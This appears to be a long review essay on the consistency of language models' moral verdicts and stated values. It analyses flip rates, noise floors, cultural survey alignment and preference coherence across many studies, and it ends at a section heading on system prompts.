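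Oh and Demberg tested four open models on balanced dilemmas, presenting each dilemma with 16 versions of the prompt that differed in labels, order, punctuation or phrasing. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The effect of wording is smaller than this figure suggests, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and their answers could vary even with identical prompts. A model that ignored wording but gave its usual answer only 88% of the time would also give the same answer to all 16 versions about 13% of the time.

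When two versions of the prompt were compared at a time, using a different separator between its parts changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, while swapping the two labels changed 37%. Some of the 11% must be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the much larger effect of the labels. On cases with no conflict between values, the models answered accurately however the prompt was phrased.

### Everyday disputes and the noise floor

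Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested models on a more realistic task, judging 2,939 Reddit disputes from January to March 2025. They chose that period to reduce the chance that the models had seen the posts in training. Four models, which newer ones have since replaced, judged each original post three times at a temperature of 0.4. Each verdict blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to decide.

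Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of every post. Three had surface edits, two retold the story from a different point of view, and six added a line meant to shift the blame. Each of the four models judged each version once, which gave about 129,000 judgments. On a smaller sample, the researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict.

| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system prompt | Free-form advice |
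|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The first column of figures is the noise floor, and the others are flip rates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits, at 7.5%, mostly stay within the noise floor of 4% to 13%. But this comparison hides some of the effect, because the noise floor is the share of disputes on which any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip is a new answer that differs from the most common of three earlier ones. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, three runs will fail to match 14% of the time, but a new answer will differ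 from the earlier majority only about 6% of the time.

When a model's verdicts vary between two options, chance alone produces a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the noise floor. The average noise floor of 8.3% therefore means that roughly 3% to 5.5% of verdicts would flip by chance. Surface edits probably have a real effect, but only of a few percentage points. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% is well above even its unadjusted noise floor. Chance could explain all of DeepSeek's flips.

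On these disputes, different models disagreed with each other far more than one model disagreed with itself. Pairs of the four models gave the same verdict on 70.8% of disputes on average, so they disagreed on about 29%. Two runs of the same model disagreed on roughly 6%. This estimate counts two of the three pairs of runs as mismatched whenever one run differs from the other two.

A verdict can also flip without changing whether the narrator is to blame. A change from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault", for example, still blames the narrator. Of the flips caused by altering the text, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame. This share varied widely between models and was only 28% for GPT-4.1, compared with 78% for Qwen. Qwen's share was higher because it seldom used the verdicts that blame everyone or no one.

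### Which disputes flip

Some verdicts are much less stable than others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that "no one at fault" flipped in 54.0% of cases, "everyone at fault" in 50.6%, "narrator at fault" in 29.8% and "other party at fault" in 8.9%. A "no one at fault" verdict flips easily because one unflattering detail about either person is enough to change it.

These percentages can't all be simple shares of the altered versions. The original verdict was "other party at fault" in 55.6% of cases. If those verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time and the rest flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%, but the reported rate is 12.4%. The researchers also give a figure of 30.2% for "no one at fault" elsewhere and do not explain the difference. On any of these figures, "other party at fault" is by far the most stable verdict.

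Edits change a model's verdict more often on disputes where its verdict also varies across repeated runs. The paper gives two ranges for the strength of this relationship. The body of the paper, which explains the method, reports correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. For the 200 disputes that each model judged 15 times, the researchers measured variation as the normalized entropy of the verdicts in runs 2 to 15, and counted a flip when the verdict on an edited version differed from the verdict in run 1.

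It is important to keep run 1 out of the measure of spread. If a model's first answer to a dispute happens to be unusual, most altered versions will seem to flip because they return to the usual verdict. If that answer also counted towards the spread, it would raise both the spread and the number of apparent flips, making their correlation look stronger than it is.

The other range, 0.37 to 0.71, appears only in the paper's abstract, which describes it as a correlation between self-consistency and flip rates but does not explain how it was calculated. It may be higher because it comes from a version that used the same runs for both measures. The range of 0.23 to 0.49 is safer to use. It means a model's inconsistency on the original text accounts for 5% to 24% of the variation in how often edits change its verdict.

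The relationship is still large enough to be useful. The predicted flip rate was 15% to 25% for disputes where a model almost always gave the same verdict, and 35% to 55% where its 15 answers split about ten to five. This is expected if all copies of a model share a leaning on each dispute. Where the leaning is weak, chance can produce either verdict, and a small edit can change which one is more likely.

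### Retelling the story

Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above any reasonable estimate of the rate expected by chance. A neutral third-person account of "the main person" flipped 27.3%. A version that stayed in the first person but removed references to the forum and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" flipped 21.3%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative. The first-person retelling makes this doubtful, because the original posts were already in the first person. Switching from "I" to "the main person" may therefore account for only about 6 of the 27 points. Most of the effect seems to come from changes that the two retellings share, including new instructions and labels.

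The labels for the original posts stated whether the narrator was "the asshole", in the forum's language, while those for the retellings stated who was at fault or in the wrong. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but hardly deserves the insult, so a model could give different verdicts and be right both times. A cleaner experiment would change the narration and keep the labels fixed.

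Having the other party tell the story is a harder test of perspective. A model that sides with whoever is speaking may give each narrator the same answer every time and still contradict itself about who is right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions using rewards it assigned itself. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous MoralChoice cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But training hardly made it more impartial, since it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, down from 45.3%.

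### The girlfriend and the tea

One of the disputes used by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva shows how hard it can be to tell whether a changed verdict is a mistake. A man writes that his girlfriend of three years often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. While he was making himself tea, she asked for an Earl Grey. He asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her to change her mind. She was upset, said she felt judged, and worried that she could not come to him if she became anxious later. He asks whether he was wrong to question her decision.

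Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced his closing question with the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here." This was meant to help him, but those three models changed their verdict to "narrator at fault". Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic" and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive". The alterations to this post changed 26 verdicts in all, 24 of them from clearing the narrator to blaming him.

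This could be called an error because he made the same tea, asked the same question and caused the same upset in each version. If fault depends on what he did, his later opinion of himself is irrelevant, and a model is wrong to find him at fault for being confident.

There is also a good case for the new verdict. His girlfriend complained that he judged her and did not listen. In the edited version he declares himself innocent, which shows the attitude she objected to. The edit also removed his doubt about whether he was wrong, which had shown some openness to her complaint. A human friend hearing the second version might reasonably judge him more harshly.

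The models behaved similarly across the whole collection, though the effect was small. Lines in which the narrator claimed to be in the right raised the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts by 1.9 percentage points, and a line reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. Surface edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions, so these shifts are unlikely to be noise. They also do not fit the simple explanation that models flatter the person asking.

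*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found a similar backfire in GPT-5.2, a newer model. In a triage dilemma where the user stated no preference, the model chose to save the young in 57% of trials. When the user preferred to save the young, that share rose to between 79% and 94%, depending on the phrasing. When the user preferred to save the old, the share also rose, to between 63% and 78%. The backfire appeared with the original sentence and all ten rewordings, which suggests that the model's reaction to a user's stated preference is stable even though its individual verdicts are hard to predict.

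### Which changes should matter

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard for which changes to a prompt should affect a model's moral judgment. The model should revise its judgment when it is told about a new harm or a violated right, but not because of small talk or the order of the arguments. The paper gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee, which you should normally keep, but not if you learn on the way that your child has had a medical emergency. A model would therefore fail this standard if it never changed its verdict or if it changed it at random.

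By this standard, the six persuasion cues should not all be grouped together, because a record of past behaviour is better evidence than the approval of the narrator's friends. The 10.8% flip rate combines all six, so readers can't tell from it whether the flips reflect good judgment or gullibility.

Even some surface edits arguably remove relevant facts. In a discussion of body image, Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight as a background detail, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Many readers would say those facts mattered. The study's two reviewers found that the central conflict can survive an edit, but a relevant fact can still be lost.

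Adding one sentence about the weather is also an easy test of whether a model can recognize irrelevant details. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two harder experiments from 2025 by Kilov and colleagues. On standard vignettes, which tend to make the moral issue obvious, models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out what mattered.

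Models respond to relevant context, though not always as people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *Between Rules and Reality*, varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in moral dilemmas and tested 22 models. These changes made nearly all the models more willing to break a moral rule. People also responded to context, but different changes affected them most.

### Changing how the verdict is elicited

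Moving the instructions within a prompt doesn't change the evidence about a dispute, so changes of this kind test consistency more clearly. On 100 unaltered posts per model, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, moving the instructions into the system prompt flipped 22.5%, and leaving them out flipped 55.0%.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, with a noise floor of 3.9%, but 39% of its verdicts flipped when the instructions moved to the system prompt, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Consistency over repeated runs is therefore a poor guide to consistency over different prompts. A company running a thousand copies of GPT-4.1 with one prompt would see them agree almost every time, but rearranging that prompt could change many of their verdicts together.

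These rates are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's first answers. The most stable verdict, "other party at fault", therefore made up a quarter of this sample but more than half of the full collection, so the sample overrepresented disputes whose verdicts change more easily. The rates for single models also come from only 100 posts each, so their margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points. The two sets of instructions also differed slightly, because the version in the system prompt used shorter definitions of the verdicts.

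Asking for the explanation first also lets a model draw on that explanation when it gives its verdict. Models blamed a single party in 67.2% of cases when they explained first, compared with 71.0% when they gave the verdict first. Writing out both sides may have led them to judge more carefully, as it can for a person, but the difference still suggests that the facts of the dispute alone did not settle the verdict.

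The 55.0% flip rate for free-form advice should be read with more caution. Without a list of verdicts to choose from, models often gave support and practical suggestions without blaming anyone. The share of answers that put the narrator at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% contained no verdict. Another model sorted these answers into the five categories, but not very reliably. On a validation sample, it assigned "no verdict" to 40% of the answers, while human annotators did so for 15% to 19%. It agreed with the annotators much more closely on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame.

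Misclassification is unlikely to explain the direction of the change, because among free-form answers that switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, 775 moved towards clearing and only 100 towards blaming. The posts still asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, so the models were not simply answering a request for advice. A chat service and a tool that requires a verdict could use the same weights yet treat the same user differently, with all instances of the same product leaning in the same direction.

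### Reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether models that reason at length before answering rely more on the facts of a dispute and less on the layout of the prompt. On 1,200 original and altered posts, four early reasoning models still flipped their verdicts in 19.4% of cases, from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

Comparing closely related models is the fairest way to judge the effect of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured procedures for 69.2% of posts with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so for 61.3% of posts, and its V3 model for 58.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% compared with 58.9%, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to reasoning.

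Some of the written reasoning included an attempt to check the conclusion, for example by considering whether it was too harsh. Disputes where this checking occurred under all three procedures got matching verdicts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for disputes where it never occurred. When one model checked its conclusion on a dispute, the others also checked theirs 85.2% of the time. This suggests that difficult disputes lead to both more checking and less stable verdicts, and that the checking itself probably did not cause the instability.

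### Newer models

More recent models appear more consistent in at least one small test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 3.5, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode. The three answers did not all match in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 4% to 13% for the equivalent measure in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, their noise floor.

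Rewording had little effect on verdicts. Madur wrote ten scenarios in two ways, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Switching on reasoning changed the verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The ethical theory that the models named as the basis for their verdicts changed more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios.

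Several features of the test make high consistency easier to reach. The models chose between two verdicts instead of five, and many of the scenarios were classic problems that were almost certainly in their training data. All five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios when reasoning was off. The reasoning was also brief in some cases, averaging only 33 tokens for Claude. With ten pairs of rewordings, a model could get a perfect score even if its true flip rate were well above zero.

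In another set of ten scenarios, Madur changed a character's race, religion, age, criminal record or other background. With reasoning on, every model gave inconsistent verdicts on one of the ten. Without it, DeepSeek was inconsistent on three, GPT-5.5 and Qwen on two each, and Claude and Gemini on one each. Most of these details should make no difference, although a criminal record could be relevant to some decisions.

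*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports much less consistency. Models had to apply one ethical theory to closely related versions of the same scenario, and the rate of inconsistent judgments reached 78% in the most extreme setting. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of how these models usually behave. The study also used few scenarios and simplified each answer before comparing it, which may have removed some qualifications.

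Tennant and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on recent models, simulating 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The conversations covered 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about decisions an AI agent might face. In each, the user gave one reason for an action and one against it. A judge model scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

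Remarks about the weather did not meaningfully change any model's advice. A relevant new fact, such as a deadline that made the original advice impractical, moved the average score on everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66. Claude was the least responsive. On the AI dilemmas, new reasons in favour of an action moved its score by only 0.15, though reasons against it still moved the score.

The verdicts changed with features of the conversation that should not have mattered. Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving both reasons in one message instead of two switched it in 10% to 24%. Tennant and colleagues used temperature zero but ran each conversation with only one seed, so there is no baseline rate of chance switching to compare these figures with, and some of the switches must be due to chance.

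The switches favoured one direction, which chance can't explain. When the two reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one. When both came in the same message, their order had no significant effect. Tennant and colleagues compare a verdict that depends on order to getting different sums from 3 + 1 and 1 + 3. The comparison is a little strict because order can carry a hint, as the researchers acknowledge. A person who raises an objection after hearing some advice may be signalling that the objection matters to them. Still, two users with the same dilemma and the same two reasons could get opposite advice from the same model only because they mentioned the reasons in a different order.

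## Stated values: a stable property or a product of the question

Verdicts on quarrels depend on many details, so it may be reasonable for a model to change some of them. Its opinions on general questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, ought to be steadier if it holds values at all. Researchers usually measure these opinions with survey questions, and they disagree about whether the answers reflect anything stable.

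Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, made an early case for stability. They put 8,005 questions on more than 300 topics to models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since replaced. More than half of the questions were translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases of a question, different questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations.

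For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to each stance, such as supporting or opposing euthanasia, instead of sampling answers. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities for two questions and $M$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

$$D(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

For each group of questions, Moore and colleagues found the distribution closest to all the answers and scored the group by the answers' average distance from it. Identical answers score 0. A switch from certain support to certain opposition scores about 0.46, the maximum with two stances. This maximum implies that the distances are square roots of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. A model that supports a topic with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on another scores about 0.2.

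Across related questions on American topics, Llama 3 had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for a group of 84 people. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while for GPT-4o the gap was only about 17%. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal.

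Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are about as consistent as people, or more so. The comparison favours the models, because the researchers had probabilities for the models but only definite answers from the people. Someone who leans 60 to 40 towards support might answer yes to one question and no to the next, which would score 0.46. A model with the same 60 to 40 split on both would score 0, although two sampled answers would disagree nearly half the time.

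A model with no opinion gets a perfect score if it's equally undecided every time, which may also explain why the base version of Llama 3, before the training that makes it a chat assistant, scored only 0.12.

### Format changes and differences between countries

Many studies give a model a cultural survey and report which country it most resembles. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that these results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Using five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they tested three assumptions: that answers stay stable when the format changes, that answers on a few issues predict answers on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer like people in a given country.

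Researchers tested stability on 180 questions with four possible answers by either reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the full text. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

In a second test of stability, models chose between cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also had this effect.

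To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had models answer for 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on the six dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same happened with real survey data from those countries, so the result is a reason to be wary of short surveys but little evidence about models in particular.

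Prompting the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries also failed to reproduce those countries' answers. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Automatically optimized prompts reduced the ratio to 1.94, so the models' answers were still farther from a country's answers, on average, than other countries' answers were.

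The stability and steering tests both use national averages as their standard. These averages are close together because averaging hides the disagreement within each country. The gap of 0.114 is about a third of one step on a four-point scale. One French person's answers might be further from the French average than the German average is.

### Noise and differences between models

Khan and colleagues did not separate chance from the effect of wording. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to do so with 12 models and ten questions from an international values survey. They asked each question ten times with the same prompt, and then with 30 system prompts that combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For model $m$ and question $q$, their noise-to-signal ratio is

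$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The numerator contains the standard deviations of the model's answers across repeated runs and across prompts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. When the ratio exceeds 1, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

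The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). The median was 0.87 and the maximum was 5.56. Three other pairs had no ratio because a model refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt.

Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two standard deviations is cautious. If chance and wording act independently, the combined noise is $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}$, which is up to 29% smaller than the sum, so some pairs just above 1 would pass. The 14 pairs above 2 would fail with either formula, so the true number of failures is between 14 and 49.

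Other features of the study lower the ratio. Nguyen and Ahmad took very few samples from the models they reached through a company's interface, and they recorded Claude Sonnet 4.6 as having no chance variation because they ran it at deterministic settings. The study's median ratio of 0.46 is therefore a lower bound.

An experiment in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) partly fills this gap. Models played the same survey respondents ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On two questions, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4 mini. Variation between runs can thus be very small in a recent model, at least at a low temperature, but it differs widely between models.

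Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots countries on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to that between some countries. This was the largest shift, while Qwen 2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11. Under neutral prompts, all ten models that answered enough questions fell in the self-expression half of the map. The data therefore support a broad claim about where the models fall on the map, but not a precise position for each one.

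### What counts as consistent

Much of this dispute comes from the studies' different standards of comparison. Moore and colleagues compared a model's changes with a complete reversal and with the changes of individual people, while Khan and colleagues compared them with the differences between countries. If a model's answer moves by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than half a step on a four-point scale, so the model looks steady compared with a complete reversal. But the change is also larger than the 0.114 that typically separates countries, so the answer is a poor basis for saying which country the model resembles.

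The noise-to-signal ratio depends on how much models differ from each other, as well as on how consistent each model is. If a model's answers vary by 1 point on a ten-point question, the ratio is 0.5 when the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2, and 2 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5, even though the model is equally consistent in both cases. A high ratio can just mean that all the models hold similar views, which would matter little to someone asking whether copies of one model agree.

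The flip rate is an even stricter measure, because it counts any change in the answer, however small. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, its answers to 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt differed from its answer to the first. That is a flip rate of 86%, but the answers were usually close together, with a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 10.

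Flip rates also depend on how many answers the model can choose from. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same questions ten times. One test was a 40-item values questionnaire with a six-point scale, and the other had 1,613 scenarios in which the model chose between two values.

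| Model | Flip rate, six-point questionnaire | Flip rate, choice between two values |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.6% |

GLM4 changed its answer at least once on every questionnaire item but never on the scenarios. Du and colleagues suggest that the number of options explains much of the difference between the tests. A model that alternates between 4 and 5 on a six-point scale counts as changing its answer, but the same small variation might never reverse a choice between two options.

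Averaging shows how answers can be noisy and reliable at once. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated the morality of described items from −10 to 10, and repeated ratings of one item had a standard deviation of about 2.5. The ratings varied partly because each request listed different items together. The averages were still almost perfectly reliable. For the average of $n$ ratings,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{repeats}}^2/n}$$

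If we assume a standard deviation of 6 between items, a single rating has a reliability of 0.85 and the average of 15 ratings has a reliability of 0.99. The model has a clear moral ordering of the items, although any single rating may be off by several points.

Several other results are consistent with stable leanings that vary in strength. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that changing the prompt mostly altered how strongly a model expressed a value and seldom changed whether the model encouraged or discouraged it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' value profiles across questionnaire languages and found correlations of at least 0.954. In the same study, wording had a moderate effect on the values models reported and very little effect on decisions guided by values.

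Changing the measurement scale does not remove every inconsistency, however. Mistral 7B never changed its questionnaire answers over ten identical runs, but Du and colleagues found that it kept its usual answer only 20.5% of the time after minor changes to the prompt. Llama 3 8B tended to pick the second option in the scenarios, and when the researchers swapped the two options, it chose the same value as before only 33% of the time. These models are small, but such answers are not evidence of a stable value.

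### Coherent preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim than Moore and colleagues. They argue in *Utility Engineering* that as models grow, their preferences form a coherent value system. They required 23 models to choose the outcome they preferred from pairs drawn from a set of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times and showed the options in both orders.

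To each model's choices they fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values an outcome. The fitted utility of outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time, and two samples disagree 27% of the time. Coherence in this sense is a property of the model's underlying probabilities. It does not require that all samples, or all instances, choose alike.

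Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also ranked options similarly when the prompt was translated, contained typing errors, used different option labels or included pages of unrelated software logs.

Some models chose option A whichever outcome it contained, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference between the outcomes rather than a lack of preferences. GPT-4o always picked A when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. The bias towards A appeared only where the two options were close in value.

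Their most striking result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues used rating scales to repeat the comparison of countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale included one.

These results are compatible if the forced choice reveals a slight preference that doesn't appear when the model can answer neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly. But a preference that disappears when the model can decline to choose is weak evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people for one.

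Exchange rates are also fragile because they depend exponentially on differences in utility. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of $N$ lives as $a\ln N + b$. If $a$ is the same for two countries, one life in the second has the same utility as $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$ lives in the first. With $a = 0.5$, increasing $b_2 - b_1$ by 0.45 multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found shifts of that size when the task around a choice changed. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while preparing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad ordering of kinds of outcome stayed the same, but rankings within a category varied and the median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47. Changing the task had a much larger effect than paraphrasing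 or changing the temperature.

The largest models were not the most consistent across contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of countries differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, compared with 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has different sets of preferences depending on context, and that those it shows under the neutral prompt are only one such set.

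Some of that sensitivity may be appropriate. A video script is written for the user to speak, so a model may choose what suits the speaker and audience instead of what it would otherwise prefer. But a safety test that measures preferences with a bare question may not predict what a model chooses when writing an article.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test coherence differently, by checking whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as every worse one.

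GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of these comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not rise steadily with size within this family. But the test is very strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. A model that handled each of the six steps correctly 91% of the time, independently, would pass only 57% of comparisons. A model can therefore have a low pass rate even if its ranking predicts most of its individual choices.

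A model may have several rankings even if one ranking fits its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues treat departures from the ranking as noise, but these departures could also come from the model using different rankings at different times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines repeated choices by a single model and reports that several rankings predict them better than one. This matters for comparing instances, because an instance that kept to one ranking throughout a conversation would differ from other instances more systematically than noise alone would cause.

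Averaging over more samples doesn't remove every inconsistency. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The difference between a model's prices for two items often didn't match the difference it gave when asked to compare them directly. More samples reduced the random error but not this disagreement between question types. The experiment concerned a customer's preferences, not the models' own, but the same problem could affect any attempt to summarize a model's values with one set of numbers.

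### Whether stated values carry over to other tasks

People rarely ask a model to choose A or B. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short choices with long answers in five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the short format, each model chose an action in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers inferred which of 301 values it favoured. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its most important values.

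The values inferred from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Answers with 10 arguments and answers with 20 agreed more with each other than with answers containing 5. Training the models as assistants made them modestly more consistent. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to the same prompts at temperature 0.9, the models were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and technology.

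The weak correlation has causes other than length. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and GPT-4o had to identify the values in each argument. Unreliable measurements also weaken any correlation between them. If each method had a reliability of 0.5, even perfectly matching values would produce a correlation of only 0.5. Nair and Wang suggest this may explain the result for one model, OLMo, whose long answers also varied a lot between samples.

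Newer models show a similar gap between stated preferences and behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven recent models have coherent rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition.

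Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the outcome the model favoured 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the work done after a direct appeal to make an effort in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better. Offering a plainly harmful outcome made the work worse. The models therefore responded to consequences in some cases, but their own rankings of the outcomes had no detectable effect on quality.

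Other studies have compared models' stated preferences with behaviour other than effort. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' stated preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns.

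## System prompts, assigned roles and who is asking

Most of the tests so far sent a model a question with no other context. A deployed instance also has a system prompt, a conversation history and often some information about the user. Any of these can shift its answers in a consistent direction, which random sampling can't do. Two instances with different contexts may therefore keep disagreeing however many samples a tester takes.

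### Who controls the context

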